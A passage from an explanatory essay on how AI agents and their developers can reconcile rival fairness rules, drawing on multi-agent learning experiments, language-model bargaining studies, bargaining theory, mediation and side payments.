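Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when agents with different welfare functions meet. In the simplest game, an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, two players each choose a composer. They get (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they differ. The utilitarian rule selects Bach, because the total is 5 instead of 4. The egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky. Nash's rule selects a shared coin toss between the two composers, which gives average payoffs of (3, 1.5). The product of those payoffs is 4.5, compared with 4 for either composer alone.

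A second game adds the temptation to cheat. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid on which two coins appear at a time. Both agents must step on the "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement coin". The agents' combined gain is highest if they always collect the cooperation coin. A rule that values the combined gain but also penalises inequality lets the agent that gains less occasionally take a disagreement coin without retaliation.

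The researchers compared these games with two that each have one obvious form of cooperation, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game. They used two learning methods. The first was the learn-and-punish method described earlier, with either the utilitarian welfare function or one that subtracts a penalty for inequality. The second was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in which each agent considers how its behaviour will change what its partner learns next. LOLA has no explicit welfare function.

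The researchers then scored the agents in *self-play*, where the agents had trained together, and in *cross-play*, where they had trained separately. A score of 0 meant cooperation had failed, and 1 meant the outcome was ideal under at least one of the experiment's welfare functions.

Agents generally cooperated in cross-play in the two games with one obvious form of cooperation. In the two lopsided games, agents with different welfare functions showed a sharp drop, compared with the slight drop described earlier for agents with the same function. LOLA agents from different pairs also often failed to match in the composer game, although they had no built-in fairness rule, because some pairs had learned to choose Bach and others Stravinsky.

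The effect also depended on which side held which rule. In the lopsided coin game, utilitarian agents paired with inequality-averse agents scored 0.12 on average, but 0.92 with the roles reversed. This is probably because, in the first case, the inequality-averse agent took disagreement coins that it considered fair compensation, and the utilitarian agent punished it for cheating. With the roles reversed, each agent was willing to give the other more than the other demanded. Such generosity doesn't solve the problem in the composer game, because two agents that each insist on the option the other prefers still fail to match.

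These results show that rival fairness rules can stop capable agents from cooperating, but they don't show how often this would happen outside the laboratory. The researchers discarded some training runs, including runs of the composer game in which utilitarian agents had learned the egalitarian outcome. In the lopsided coin game, nearly all the LOLA agents leaned towards equality, so the researchers split them into two groups based on small differences. Pairing agents from different groups led to little extra failure.

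### An agent that can change its rule

Stastny and colleagues also built a *norm-adaptive* agent, which can follow more than one fairness rule. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a list of acceptable welfare functions and pick one, either at random or by preference.
2. Watch the other agent and check whether its behaviour fits the chosen function.
3. If the behaviour fits another acceptable function, treat this as a disagreement and pick again from the list.
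4. If the behaviour looks like defection, punish it.

The agent checks for disagreement before it checks for defection, so it doesn't punish a partner for following a different fairness rule. In the composer game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. In the coin game, the worst pairing's score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent could use both rules, and to 0.69 when the inequality-averse agent could use both instead.

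However, a flexible agent ends up following an inflexible partner's scheme. If B's agent accepts X or Y and A's agent accepts only X, B's agent keeps picking until it picks X, and from then on B gets 1. A developer that expects flexible partners therefore has a reason to shorten its own agent's list of acceptable schemes. These are the average payoffs once the agents have settled on a scheme or failed to find one, assuming a flexible agent picks X and Y equally often.

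| | B accepts only Y | B accepts X or Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts only X** | (0, 0) | (10, 1) |
| **A accepts X or Y** | (6, 4) | (8, 2.5) |

A does better with a short list if the chance that B has one is below 25 per cent, and B does better with one if the chance that A has one is below 60 per cent. In the equilibrium where both developers choose at random, both agents have short lists 15 per cent of the time, and in those cases they never cooperate. Flexibility makes failure less common, but each developer now wants the other's agent to be the flexible one.

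Stastny and colleagues proved that better design can't completely remove this trade-off. Suppose A's program is its half of an equilibrium that produces X, and B's program is its half of an equilibrium that produces Y. When the two programs meet, A can't get more than 6. If it could, A would gain by switching from its Y program to its X program, so Y would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, B can't get more than 1. An agent flexible enough to beat these limits can no longer be part of such an equilibrium, so some partner can exploit it. Payoffs can also fall below these limits. If both programs treat the disagreement as cheating and punish it permanently, each side can get no more than its minimax value, about 1.3 for A and 0.7 for B.

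### Tests with language models

Stastny and colleagues experimented in 2021 on small agents that each learned a single game. Language models have habits from much broader training and can talk before they act, but they show some of the same pattern. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma but that the opposite is true in Bach or Stravinsky. In a repeated version of that game, *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

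Two copies of the same model can still fail to coordinate. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) paired copies of the same model and found that they coordinated well when their interests were aligned. When their preferences differed, some models did worse than the equilibrium benchmark, because the copies reasoned identically and had no way to decide which of them should yield. The copies had the same outlook, so their failure to coordinate isn't evidence of normative disagreement.

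Models from different developers behave differently. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, and the developer predicted them better than the model's size or generation did. But cooperation rates don't show which division of a surplus a model treats as fair. When the models each demanded a share of a fixed sum, their average demands against other models ranged only from 32 to 51 per cent, so most were compatible. The games between different models covered 16 mostly cheaper models, not the strongest ones.

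*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models divided goods differently from people. GPT-4o came closest to human choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B were less consistent, and when there were many goods they often proposed divisions that met no clear standard of fairness or efficiency. Two such models could disagree about fairness without either having a stable rule that the other could learn.

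The most encouraging evidence comes from *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), in which pairs of agents bought resources for private projects from a shared pool. Both agents got nothing if together they ordered more than the pool held. Each could send up to five messages before buying. In the games with the most conflict, a pair made up of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini earned 79.8 per cent of the best possible joint reward, compared with 63.7 per cent for two copies of Sonnet and 68.2 per cent for two copies of GPT-5 mini. For pairs of the same model, talking raised the average in these games from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent.

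The experiment doesn't contradict the 2021 results, because Yao and colleagues didn't give the agents rival fairness rules. They also designed the games so that the best joint outcome could favour either agent equally. The models often defaulted to equal splits, even when another plan would have earned more. That shared habit helps in a balanced game, but A and B couldn't use it to decide whether "equal" means equal payoffs, equal fractions of each side's best payoff or something else.

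Clifton's warning about testing agents in isolation also applies to language models. In simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 got 37.9 per cent of the surplus when buying from a copy of itself, but 54.7 per cent when buying from other developers' models. A developer that tested GPT-5.2 only against copies would have underestimated its share as a buyer in a mixed market.

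### Making unfair demands unprofitable

B's developer needs an agent that can work with a partner who honestly disagrees about fairness without rewarding one who pretends to. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. In the paper's example, two players get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. A player who considers (12, 12) fair should refuse (11, 13), because accepting would reward the other side for its idea of fairness. The player can accept (10, 11), because the other side gets 11 instead of 12 and so gains nothing by claiming a different idea of fairness.

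*Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post, developed this idea mathematically. Each player defines the set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited, and the players choose an efficient point from the overlap. In one example, two players could get 1 each, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. Each also insists that the other's payoff fall slightly whenever its own does. They still cooperate to some extent, but they get about 0.77 each instead of 1 because both ask for too much.

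Yudkowsky later suggested accepting unfair offers with some probability. *Ultimatum game* explains this with an example in which one player proposes how to divide $10, and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. A responder that thinks $5 each is fair accepts an offer of $4 with a probability of 83 per cent. The proposer then expects $4.98 (0.83 × $6), slightly less than the $5 it would get from a fair offer. The responder expects $3.32, while always refusing would get it nothing.

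*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a 2024 post, extends the method to other games. The agent divides what the other side would get from a fair deal by what the other side demands, and accepts with a probability slightly below the result. Suppose B considers Y fair. A would get 6 from Y but plays X, which gives A 10 if B accepts. B accepts X with probability 0.59, just under 6/10. A then expects 5.9 from X and does better by playing Y.

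| B's policy | If A always plays X | If A plays whichever scheme pays it best |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any scheme | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Always refuse X | (0, 0) | (6, 4) |
| Accept X with probability 0.59 | (5.9, 0.59) | (6, 4) |

Accepting X some of the time is never worse for B than always refusing it. It is also better than accepting everything if at least about one in eight A-type partners would respond by switching to Y. B can calculate how often to accept X from A's payoffs alone, so it doesn't have to compare A's units with its own. But A could exploit this by understating what X is worth to it. If A convinced B that X was worth only 7, B would accept almost six times in seven, and A's expected payoff would be about 8.6.

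The method loses much of the surplus when the other side's disagreement is sincere. If A's developer believes in maximising the total and keeps playing X, 41 per cent of dealings fail and the average total falls from 11 to about 6.5. The loss grows with the distance between the two ideas of fairness. The $4 offer fails only 17 per cent of the time, but if A's agent considered X fair and used the same method against a demand for Y, it would accept less than a quarter of the time, because it would have to keep B's expected payoff below 1.

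Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful alternative, in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. On average, A would get 6 and B would get 1, the same limits that Stastny and colleagues later derived. To reach those averages, the agents would use X about 53 per cent of the time and Y about 12 per cent, and make no deal the rest of the time. However, A's payoff would depend only on B's idea of fairness. A would lose nothing by claiming that B deserved even less, so a little spite or error could reduce B's share to nothing. Yudkowsky's version adds a small penalty to discourage this.

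That penalty may be too small if enough agents are pushovers who always accept X. If 2.5 per cent of B-type agents are pushovers and the rest accept X with probability 0.59, A expects slightly more than 6 from playing X against everyone. If the rest accepted with probability 0.5, X would be worth playing only if more than a fifth were pushovers, but more dealings with sincere partners would fail. This could matter in practice, because *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most offers in a trading game. People are tougher than Yudkowsky's rule requires. In one experiment that *Ultimatum game* cites, responders accepted $4 about 79 per cent of the time and $3 only 45 per cent, so a proposer who offered $3 could expect $3.15.

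Early commitment is a problem for this method too. One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, which describes the same method, objected that a proposer may have committed to its offer before hearing the responder's policy. Yudkowsky answers that an agent known to accept such offers will attract more of them. But a developer that builds an X-only agent can make the same argument about agents known to give way. *Ultimatum game* acknowledges that nobody has formally derived the proposed equilibrium from a theory of rational choice.

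Second offers cause a further difficulty. If A can play Y after B refuses X, trying X first gives A about 8.4 on average (0.59 × 10 + 0.41 × 6), compared with 6 for playing Y at once. B can't remove this advantage by accepting X less often, because any chance of getting 10 raises A's average above 6 as long as A can count on getting Y afterwards. The same problem arises if A's program can see B's random draw before choosing a scheme. B therefore has to hide the draw and sometimes refuse Y after refusing X. It will then lose some good deals with partners who had an honest reason to change their offer.

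## Whether a fairness rule can be neutral

Two developers could avoid these clashes by building the same fairness rule into both agents, but neither is likely to accept a rule that seems to favour the other. They would want a neutral rule, but "neutral" has several meanings, and a rule can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

A rule is *anonymous* if its result doesn't depend on who the parties are, so A and B would swap shares if they swapped payoffs. All five rules described earlier are anonymous. Anonymity is easy to achieve and guarantees little. For example, a rule that always picks the scheme preferred by whichever side could gain most is also anonymous, and in this game it gives A 10 and B 1.

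A rule is *even-handed* if its effects favour nobody. No rule can be even-handed here without a prior view of what each side deserves, because every efficient choice gives one side less than some other choice would. One such view is that both sides should gain the same amount, and another is that each should get the same fraction of its best possible gain. These two views lead to different splits.

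A rule is *manipulation-proof* if neither side can raise its payoff by altering the rule's inputs, which are the disagreement point, the payoff numbers and the list of schemes. The table gives the results, in the original units, of changing one input at a time.

| Rule | Original game | A can get 4 alone | B's numbers tripled | Z removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 4) | (7.67, 2.75) | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
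| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.8, 3.4) | (7.67, 2.75) | (6.8, 3.4) | (7.39, 2.96) |
| Egalitarian | (4.4, 4.4) | (7.14, 3.14) | (7.85, 2.62) | (6, 4) |
| Utilitarian | (10, 1) | (10, 1) | (6, 4) | (10, 1) |
| Relative utilitarian | (6, 4) | X and Y tie | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |

Every rule changes its answer in at least one column.

### A stronger fallback

Suppose A's agent can earn 4 without B, perhaps through an older protocol it shares with another partner. The disagreement point becomes (4, 0). Y already gave A more than 4, so A didn't need a better offer to stay in the deal. Nash's rule still raises A's payoff from 6 to 7.67, and the egalitarian rule raises it from 4.4 to 7.14. Both rules divide only what the parties gain over their fallbacks, and A's first 4 no longer counts as a gain. This helps developers that already have other partners, which will often be the large ones.

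Using less information about payoffs would not remove the problem. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* considers rules that use only each side's ranking of the options. Two people who both want more cake have identical rankings, so such a rule could give them different shares only if they would fare differently without a deal.

Whether A's fallback should count depends on when A can collect it. If A earns the income for as long as the talks last, it has less reason to settle quickly, and the payoffs of patient bargainers in Rubinstein's model approach (7.67, 2.75). If A can get its fallback of 4 only by ending the talks for good, the payoffs still approach (6, 4), because B knows that A would lose 2 by leaving. A program that represents the fallback as a single number treats both cases the same.

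A party can also create a fallback to improve its share. In Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), each player first commits to a threat that it will carry out if the talks fail. The two threats together set the disagreement point, and Nash's rule then divides the gains. In the original game, A can do no better than threaten to insist on X, and B can do no better than threaten to insist on Z. Those threats lead to (0, 0), so the split stays at (6, 4).

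Now suppose A could also cut B off from a shared data service, which would lower B's payoff by 3 and A's own by 1. The disagreement point becomes (−1, −3), and Nash's rule gives about (7.2, 3.1). A gains 1.2 from a threat it never carries out. A gains more from the same threat under the egalitarian rule, 1.6, as the outcome moves from (4.4, 4.4) to (6, 4).

A standard could prevent this by fixing the fallback at (0, 0), regardless of what each party could get alone. A party with a good alternative might then leave. Under the egalitarian rule, a developer that could get 4 alone would still accept 4.4, but one that could get 5 would not.

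### Payoff claims that nobody can check

Tripling B's numbers doesn't change what B wants, but it changes B's payoff under both rules. The egalitarian rule cuts it from 4.4 to 2.62, because B now seems to gain a lot from every scheme. The utilitarian rule raises it from 1 to 4, because the total now depends more on B. B's developer would therefore want to report small numbers under the egalitarian rule and large numbers under the utilitarian rule.

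Nash's rule is unaffected by the scale of the reported payoffs but still depends on their proportions. Suppose B's developer reports −10 for X, meaning B would prefer no deal, 4 for Y and 12 for Z. The rule then mixes Y and Z equally. The true payoffs are (4, 4.5), so B gains 0.5 by lying and A loses 2. A can do the same by reporting 18 for X, 6 for Y and −10 for Z, which yields (7.67, 2.75) if B is honest.

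If both developers tell these lies, the rule selects Y again. If each goes further and claims that only its own favourite is better than no deal, there may be no option that both accept, in which case they get nothing. Readable code offers limited protection, because it can show which numbers an agent uses but not whether they match what its user wants.

*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studies such lies, and *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) sets out its result and later ones. Suppose both sides want more of a single good and everyone knows this, so they can lie only about how much they dislike risk. Under Nash's rule, each side does best to claim the greatest tolerance for risk that the rules allow, whatever the other side claims, so they end up with equal shares. In the earlier tariff example, the cautious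 candidate country would claim to be neutral about risk and get a tariff of one half instead of one third. By lying, it would avoid a penalty for caution that many people would consider unfair.

When two sides divide several goods and their preferences are secret, neither has a claim that is best whatever the other says. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, showed that under a class of rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, strategic lying can lead to the same division as a market in which the two sides start with equal incomes. Kıbrıs extended the analysis to parties that own different things at the start, and to every rule that is efficient and leaves nobody below their fallback.

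In the equilibria where both sides claim the simplest preferences (a fixed value for each unit of each good), the outcome is the same as under trade at market prices. It then depends on what each side owned beforehand, not on which of these rules they adopted. Some other equilibria waste part of the gains, even though the rule is efficient when both sides report honestly. The market result doesn't carry over directly to A and B's game, because X, Y and Z are not goods they can trade in small amounts. But it is still a reason not to compare rules only by how they treat honest parties.

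### Options that nobody uses

Because Z raises B's payoff under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule even when it is unused, B's developer has a reason to keep Z available and to invent more extreme schemes. For example, adding a scheme worth 6.6 to B and almost nothing to A would move the split to about (6, 4), even though the agents would never use it. Under Nash's rule, adding a scheme that the agents never use does not change the split, because the rule satisfies an independence axiom.

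That axiom doesn't help if a third party changes the market rules when a new option appears. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) call one such case the "Poisoned Apple" effect in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*. Someone releases a model that no one ends up using, a regulator changes the market rules in response, and one side gains while the other loses.

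They used data from GLEE, an existing benchmark in which 13 language models had played about 80,000 games of bargaining, buying and selling, and persuasion. Alice and Bob each choose a model to act for them. A regulator chooses the market rules, such as whether the agents can exchange messages, how many rounds they have, and what they know about each other. There are 8 possible sets of rules for bargaining, 12 for buying and selling, and 8 for persuasion. The analysis has four steps:

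1. For each set of rules, take the average payoffs of every pair of available models and find the equilibria in Alice's and Bob's choice of model.
2. Let the regulator pick the rules whose equilibria score highest, on average, for either fairness or efficiency.
3. Add one model to the list and repeat the first two steps.
4. Compare the payoffs before and after.

In one bargaining example, four models are available at first and the regulator maximises fairness. Alice uses Llama 3.3 70B and Bob uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Alice gets 0.49 and Bob gets 0.50, for a fairness score of 1.00. Alice then releases Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the market rules stayed the same, she would switch to it, her payoff would rise to 0.51, Bob's would fall to 0.40, and fairness would drop to 0.976.

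The regulator instead switches to rules under which each agent knows how patient the other is. Alice now prefers Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Bob prefers Gemini 2.0 Flash, so neither uses the new model. Fairness recovers to 0.99, but Alice gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. The switch protects Bob, who would have got 0.40 without it, but he is still worse off than before the release.

The fairness score makes a change like this look smaller than it is. It subtracts from 1 four times the squared distance from an even split, so a 55–45 split scores 0.99 and a 60–40 split scores 0.96. A regulator that watched only this score would consider the market almost perfectly fair.

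Shapira and colleagues made more than 50,000 such comparisons. Of the cases where a release helped one side and hurt the other, up to roughly three in ten involved a model that nobody used; the share was 25.0 per cent for bargaining under a regulator that maximised fairness. After 43 to 53 per cent of all releases, the old market rules were no longer the best by the regulator's measure.

Letting the regulator ban one model made things worse at first, raising the share from 25.0 to 40.6 per cent in bargaining and from 12.8 to 23.3 per cent in buying and selling. The regulator doesn't necessarily ban the new model, because banning a different one and changing the rules may score higher. With more bans available, the share eventually fell as the regulator banned more of the models that could act as threats.

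These figures measure how exposed such markets are to manipulation, not how often anyone manipulates them. The researchers added models to the list mechanically, and no developer chose a release for its strategic effect. The regulator knew every payoff, there were only two parties, and all the models date from early 2025 or earlier. The fairness results for buying and selling also depend on a debatable definition of fairness that gives a perfect score when no trade takes place. However, the games came from a benchmark built for another purpose, so the researchers did not design them to produce the effect.

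### Choosing a rule before knowing one's position

Developers could instead look for neutrality in how they choose the rule. If neither knows whether it will be in A's position or B's, neither can pick a rule to suit itself. If the two positions are equally likely, both would choose X because it has the largest total.

This agreement is fragile, because a developer prefers X to Y only if it expects to be in A's position in more than three sevenths (about 43 per cent) of its dealings. If one developer expects to be in A's position 60 per cent of the time, the other expects it only 40 per cent and will insist on Y. A large firm and a small one can probably foresee a difference at least that large in their future dealings.

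Experiments suggest another reason to decide early: people judge fairness differently once they know their own position. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate under the threat of a strike costly to both sides. Each side's idea of a fair outcome favoured its own interests, and larger biases predicted longer strikes. The bias grew when the negotiators had more background information and when a strike would cost one side more than the other. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) also found the bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

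Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a way to reduce self-serving bias. They had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a $100,000 lawsuit about a motorcycle accident. Both students in a pair read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a judge had awarded. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes that passed without agreement. If they didn't settle, the judge's award applied.

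Half the pairs of plaintiffs and defendants first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Of these pairs, 4 per cent failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the others. In the other pairs, plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $21,800 more than defendants did. Listing weaknesses cut that gap to about $4,700 and halved the legal costs. In earlier work by the same researchers, telling people about the bias had made no difference, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

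The evidence that ignorance of one's role prevents disputes is weaker. A 1995 experiment by the same three researchers and Colin Camerer found fewer settlements among people who learnt their role before reading the case than among those who learnt it afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found a difference in the same direction, but it was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They also found that the difference came from how people weighed the legal arguments, which fits the original explanation.

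The experiments used students arguing about an accident, and nobody has run them on developers choosing a standard. But listing the weaknesses of one's own proposal takes little effort, and it works even when both sides know which position they hold.

### A fair lottery

A shared coin toss easily resolves the dispute over communication formats because the two sides' payoffs mirror each other. Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a mediator toss the coin and tell each side which format to use.

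A and B's payoffs don't mirror each other, so equal odds are harder to define. The result of a lottery over schemes depends on how many versions of each scheme are listed. An equal chance of X, Y or Z gives A an average of 6, but if B's developer adds a second version of Z under another name, A's average drops to 5. A lottery over which side chooses the scheme avoids this problem. It gives an even chance of X or Z, with average payoffs of 6 for A and 3 for B, but this outcome falls short of Y.

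The parties could still use that lottery as their fallback, playing it only if they failed to agree on something better. Both would do at least as well under Y, or under a mixture of X and Y that gives B at least 3. With (6, 3) as the disagreement point, Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both give about (6.7, 3.5), the egalitarian rule gives about (6.6, 3.6), and the utilitarian rule gives (7.3, 3). A's payoff now varies by less than 1 across the four rules, whereas in the original game it ranged from 4.4 to 10. Either side would therefore lose much less from a poor choice of rule.

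B's developer can still influence this arrangement by adding to the list of schemes. If it added the scheme worth 6.6 to B and almost nothing to A, B would choose that scheme whenever it won the draw. The lottery would then average about (5, 3.8), and A could expect between 5 and 6.3 from any agreement that improved on the lottery. To prevent this, the developers would have to agree on the list before anyone could add to it.

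A lottery is also fair only before the draw. If A and B toss a coin once to choose a standard that will last ten years, one of them gets the scheme it likes less for the whole period. If they draw again each time they deal with each other, the results can average out, provided the agents can follow more than one scheme.

### Mediators for the design of agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediation should begin before the agents meet, when people choose which agents to deploy. The mediator could be a platform that hosts the agents. It might restrict the available designs, pay people to use certain ones, recommend a combination, or control what each side knows.

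In the contract example, only one side can add the market-price tool, which helps that side slightly and hurts the other side much more. If the platform banned the tool, both sides would still choose cheap models. The total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, but the side with the tool would lose 0.05. The ban would be anonymous because it applies to everyone, but it would constrain only the side that can add the tool.

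Payments can be even less neutral, although they may cost the mediator nothing. In the format dispute, the mediator can promise a bonus of 8 to any side that uses free-form language while the other uses the structured format. Free-form language is then the better choice for each side, whatever the other does, so both use it and the mediator never pays. The first side gets 5 and the second gets 3. Promising the bonus for the structured format instead would reverse those payoffs, also at no cost, so the mediator decides who gets the larger share.

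The researchers also tested mediation on bargaining data from GLEE, with the same 13 models. Without a mediator, Alice chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they got about 0.047 and 0.026 respectively. Restricting both to Google's Gemini models, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash, raised the total by about 11 per cent. When Gemini 1.5 Flash was allowed, there was a second equilibrium with a lower total than without intervention. Recommending pairs of models and giving vouchers to people who followed the recommendation raised the total by about 30 per cent. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the original total.

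These gains are in the sum of the payoffs, which was the mediator's goal. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a mediator could instead minimise the gap between the two payoffs or maximise their product, but choosing among these goals again means choosing a fairness rule. A mediator that aims for equality could also be manipulated through an unused model, as the regulator can be, and the power to restrict models made that problem worse for the regulator.

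They acknowledge that people who did well without mediation may object if it leaves them worse off, and that a rule against certain designs can hurt toolmakers who had no part in the dealing. They suggest, among other things, requiring that mediation leave nobody worse off. For A and B, that requirement allows any of X, Y and Z if the agents would otherwise mismatch. If the agents already use one of the three, it forbids switching to either of the others.

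## Side payments for adopting a lopsided standard

A and B can still switch schemes without leaving either side worse off if the side that gains compensates the side that loses with a *side payment*. Suppose they use Y and their payoffs are in money. Switching to X gives A 4 more and B 3 less, so if A pays B 3.5 to agree, each ends up 0.5 ahead.

The general argument for side payments is that the parties can choose the scheme with the largest total and then divide that total with a payment. X produces 11, and a payment of *p* from A to B turns (10, 1) into (10 − *p*, 1 + *p*). Y and Z are no longer efficient, because X with the right payment is better for both sides. The choice of fairness rule also matters less, because the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all divide the gain over the disagreement point equally, while the two utilitarian rules accept any division of the 11.

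### The default sets the price

How much A should pay depends on what happens if they make no deal.

| Without a deal | Least B accepts for X | Most A pays for X | Payment that splits the gain equally | Result (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gets anything | −1 | 10 | 4.5 | (5.5, 5.5) |
| They stay with Y | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | (6.5, 4.5) |
| They stay with Z | 4 | 8 | 6 | (4, 7) |
| They stay with X | 0 | 0 | 0 | (10, 1) |

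The −1 means that B would pay up to 1 to get X if the alternative were nothing. The agents use X in every row, but A's payoff ranges from 4 to 10. Developers who agree to adopt X with compensation can therefore still argue about what would have happened otherwise. B would gain 2.5 by getting Z accepted as the interim standard instead of Y, even if everyone expected X to replace it within a week.

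An equal split of the total can also fail. It requires A to pay 4.5, which would leave A with 5.5. If the default were Y, A would refuse, because it already gets 6 under Y.

### Compatibility between large and small firms

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities Competition and Compatibility*, analysed markets where a product is worth more to each buyer when more people use compatible products. Firms can become compatible by adopting a common standard, which needs every adopter's consent, or one firm can build an adapter by itself, as Honeywell did in the 1960s with a program that let its computers run software written for IBM's.

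Without side payments, a standard succeeds only if it raises every adopter's profit by more than that firm's cost of adopting it. In a two-firm market, the larger firm is more likely to refuse, because compatibility evens out the market shares. Suppose a standard costs each firm 1 to adopt and raises the small firm's profit by 4 but the large firm's by only 0.5. The large firm would refuse it. If the firms can pay each other, the standard only has to raise their joint profit by more than their joint cost, and it does, by 4.5 against 2. The small firm can then pay the large one to join, so compensation sometimes goes to the stronger firm.

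When firms pay each other to adopt a standard, the payments don't compensate anyone else. In the main version of the model, full compatibility always benefits buyers, but the firms can't capture all of that benefit. They may therefore reject a standard that would be good for society as a whole, even if they can pay each other freely. Firms may also adopt a standard that is bad for society if it covers only some of them, because its members ignore the losses of firms left outside. Sharing costs may make such a standard more likely. One AI developer could likewise pay another to adopt a protocol that hurts a third.

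Payments can also prevent compatibility. A large firm may pay a smaller rival not to build an adapter that the rival could build alone, or spend the money on lawsuits to stop it. In a survey of research on switching costs and network effects, Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably seek incompatibility too often, because it is often more profitable even when it is inefficient, especially for dominant firms. Payments among developers will not bring about a shared protocol that would lower their combined profits.

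### Getting the money across

The basic argument assumes that B receives everything A pays. If the default is Y, B must receive at least 3 and A will pay at most 4, so the deal fails if taxes, fees or currency risk absorb more than a quarter of the payment. If the default is Z, the deal can still work if up to half the payment is lost. The payment must also reach whoever bears the loss, and it may not if B's developer keeps the money while B's users get the worse terms.

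B also needs to trust that A will pay. If A stops paying after B has rebuilt its systems around X, B's threat to refuse is weak, because in a single dealing B gets 1 by continuing with X and nothing by refusing. If A pays everything in advance, A risks B taking the money and going back to demanding Z. Paying a small amount in each dealing limits what either side can lose.

Readable code solves this problem if the agents control the money. A's program could play X and transfer 4.5 in the same interaction if B's program plays X. Each program could punish deviations as in the proof of the folk theorem. A promise that an agent can't carry out itself, such as a future seat on a committee, needs an ordinary contract.

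### When only B knows what B would lose

B has a reason to exaggerate its loss if A can't check it. Suppose the default is Y and B would lose either 1 or 3 under X, but only B knows which. A gains 4 from X either way. If A knew the loss, splitting the net gain equally would mean paying B 2.5 for the small loss and 3.5 for the large one. So if B's loss is 1, it gains 1.5 by admitting it and 2.5 by claiming to lose 3.

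B can make the larger claim believable by delaying the deal. If it waits until the gains from a deal have lost 40 per cent of their value, a lying B would get 1.5 instead of 2.5 and no longer has a reason to lie. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that takes about five years, and B has to wait that long to prove its claim even if it really does lose 3.

In the doctoral thesis *Organizing Cooperation*, Harstad (2003) studied this kind of delay between two regions that must agree on a joint project. Each region holds out to appear reluctant, so that the other will contribute more. Side payments let the regions trade, and the direction of trade a region proposes can reveal its preferences, which makes delay less necessary. But side payments can also increase the conflict of interest, which gives each region more reason to hold out. In *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation*,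 Harstad (2007) derived conditions under which prohibiting side payments is efficient.

A ban on side payments could help in A and B's game. Suppose they have no default and, without payments, would adopt Y at once for a total of 10. Allowing payments raises the possible total to 11, but lets them argue over any payment between −1 and 10. At the same discount rate, a delay of just over eleven months would cancel the gain of 1, and the war of attrition between rival standards could easily last longer than that. The case for payments is stronger if A and B would otherwise be stuck with Z, because X would then add 4 to the total.

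Developers can also build reluctance into their agents. *Do side payments help?* (Harstad, 2008) examined principals who send delegates to negotiate. Either developers or users could be the principals. Payments may be needed to bring in a party that would otherwise lose from a project. But when payments are possible, each principal appoints a delegate that values the project less than the principal does, in order to improve its bargaining position. The delegates then approve too few projects.

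Suppose the default is Y and B's developer deploys an agent that values X at 0.5 instead of 1. If the agents evenly split the gain they see, A's payment to B rises from 3.5 to 3.75. If A's developer responds with an agent that values X at 9.4 instead of 10, A's agent sees a gain of 3.4 from switching to X and B's sees a loss of 3.5. No payment satisfies both, so they stay with Y and lose the extra 1 that X would have produced.

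Compensation can also weaken the incentive to invest before the negotiation. In another part of the thesis, Harstad considered countries that vote on a joint project after investing in their ability to benefit from it. If nearly all must approve, the winners have to compensate most of the losers, so countries invest too little. Suppose A could spend 3 to raise its payoff under X from 10 to 14. If the two sides will later split the total equally, A keeps only 2 of the extra 4 and won't invest.

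### Promises that nobody has to keep

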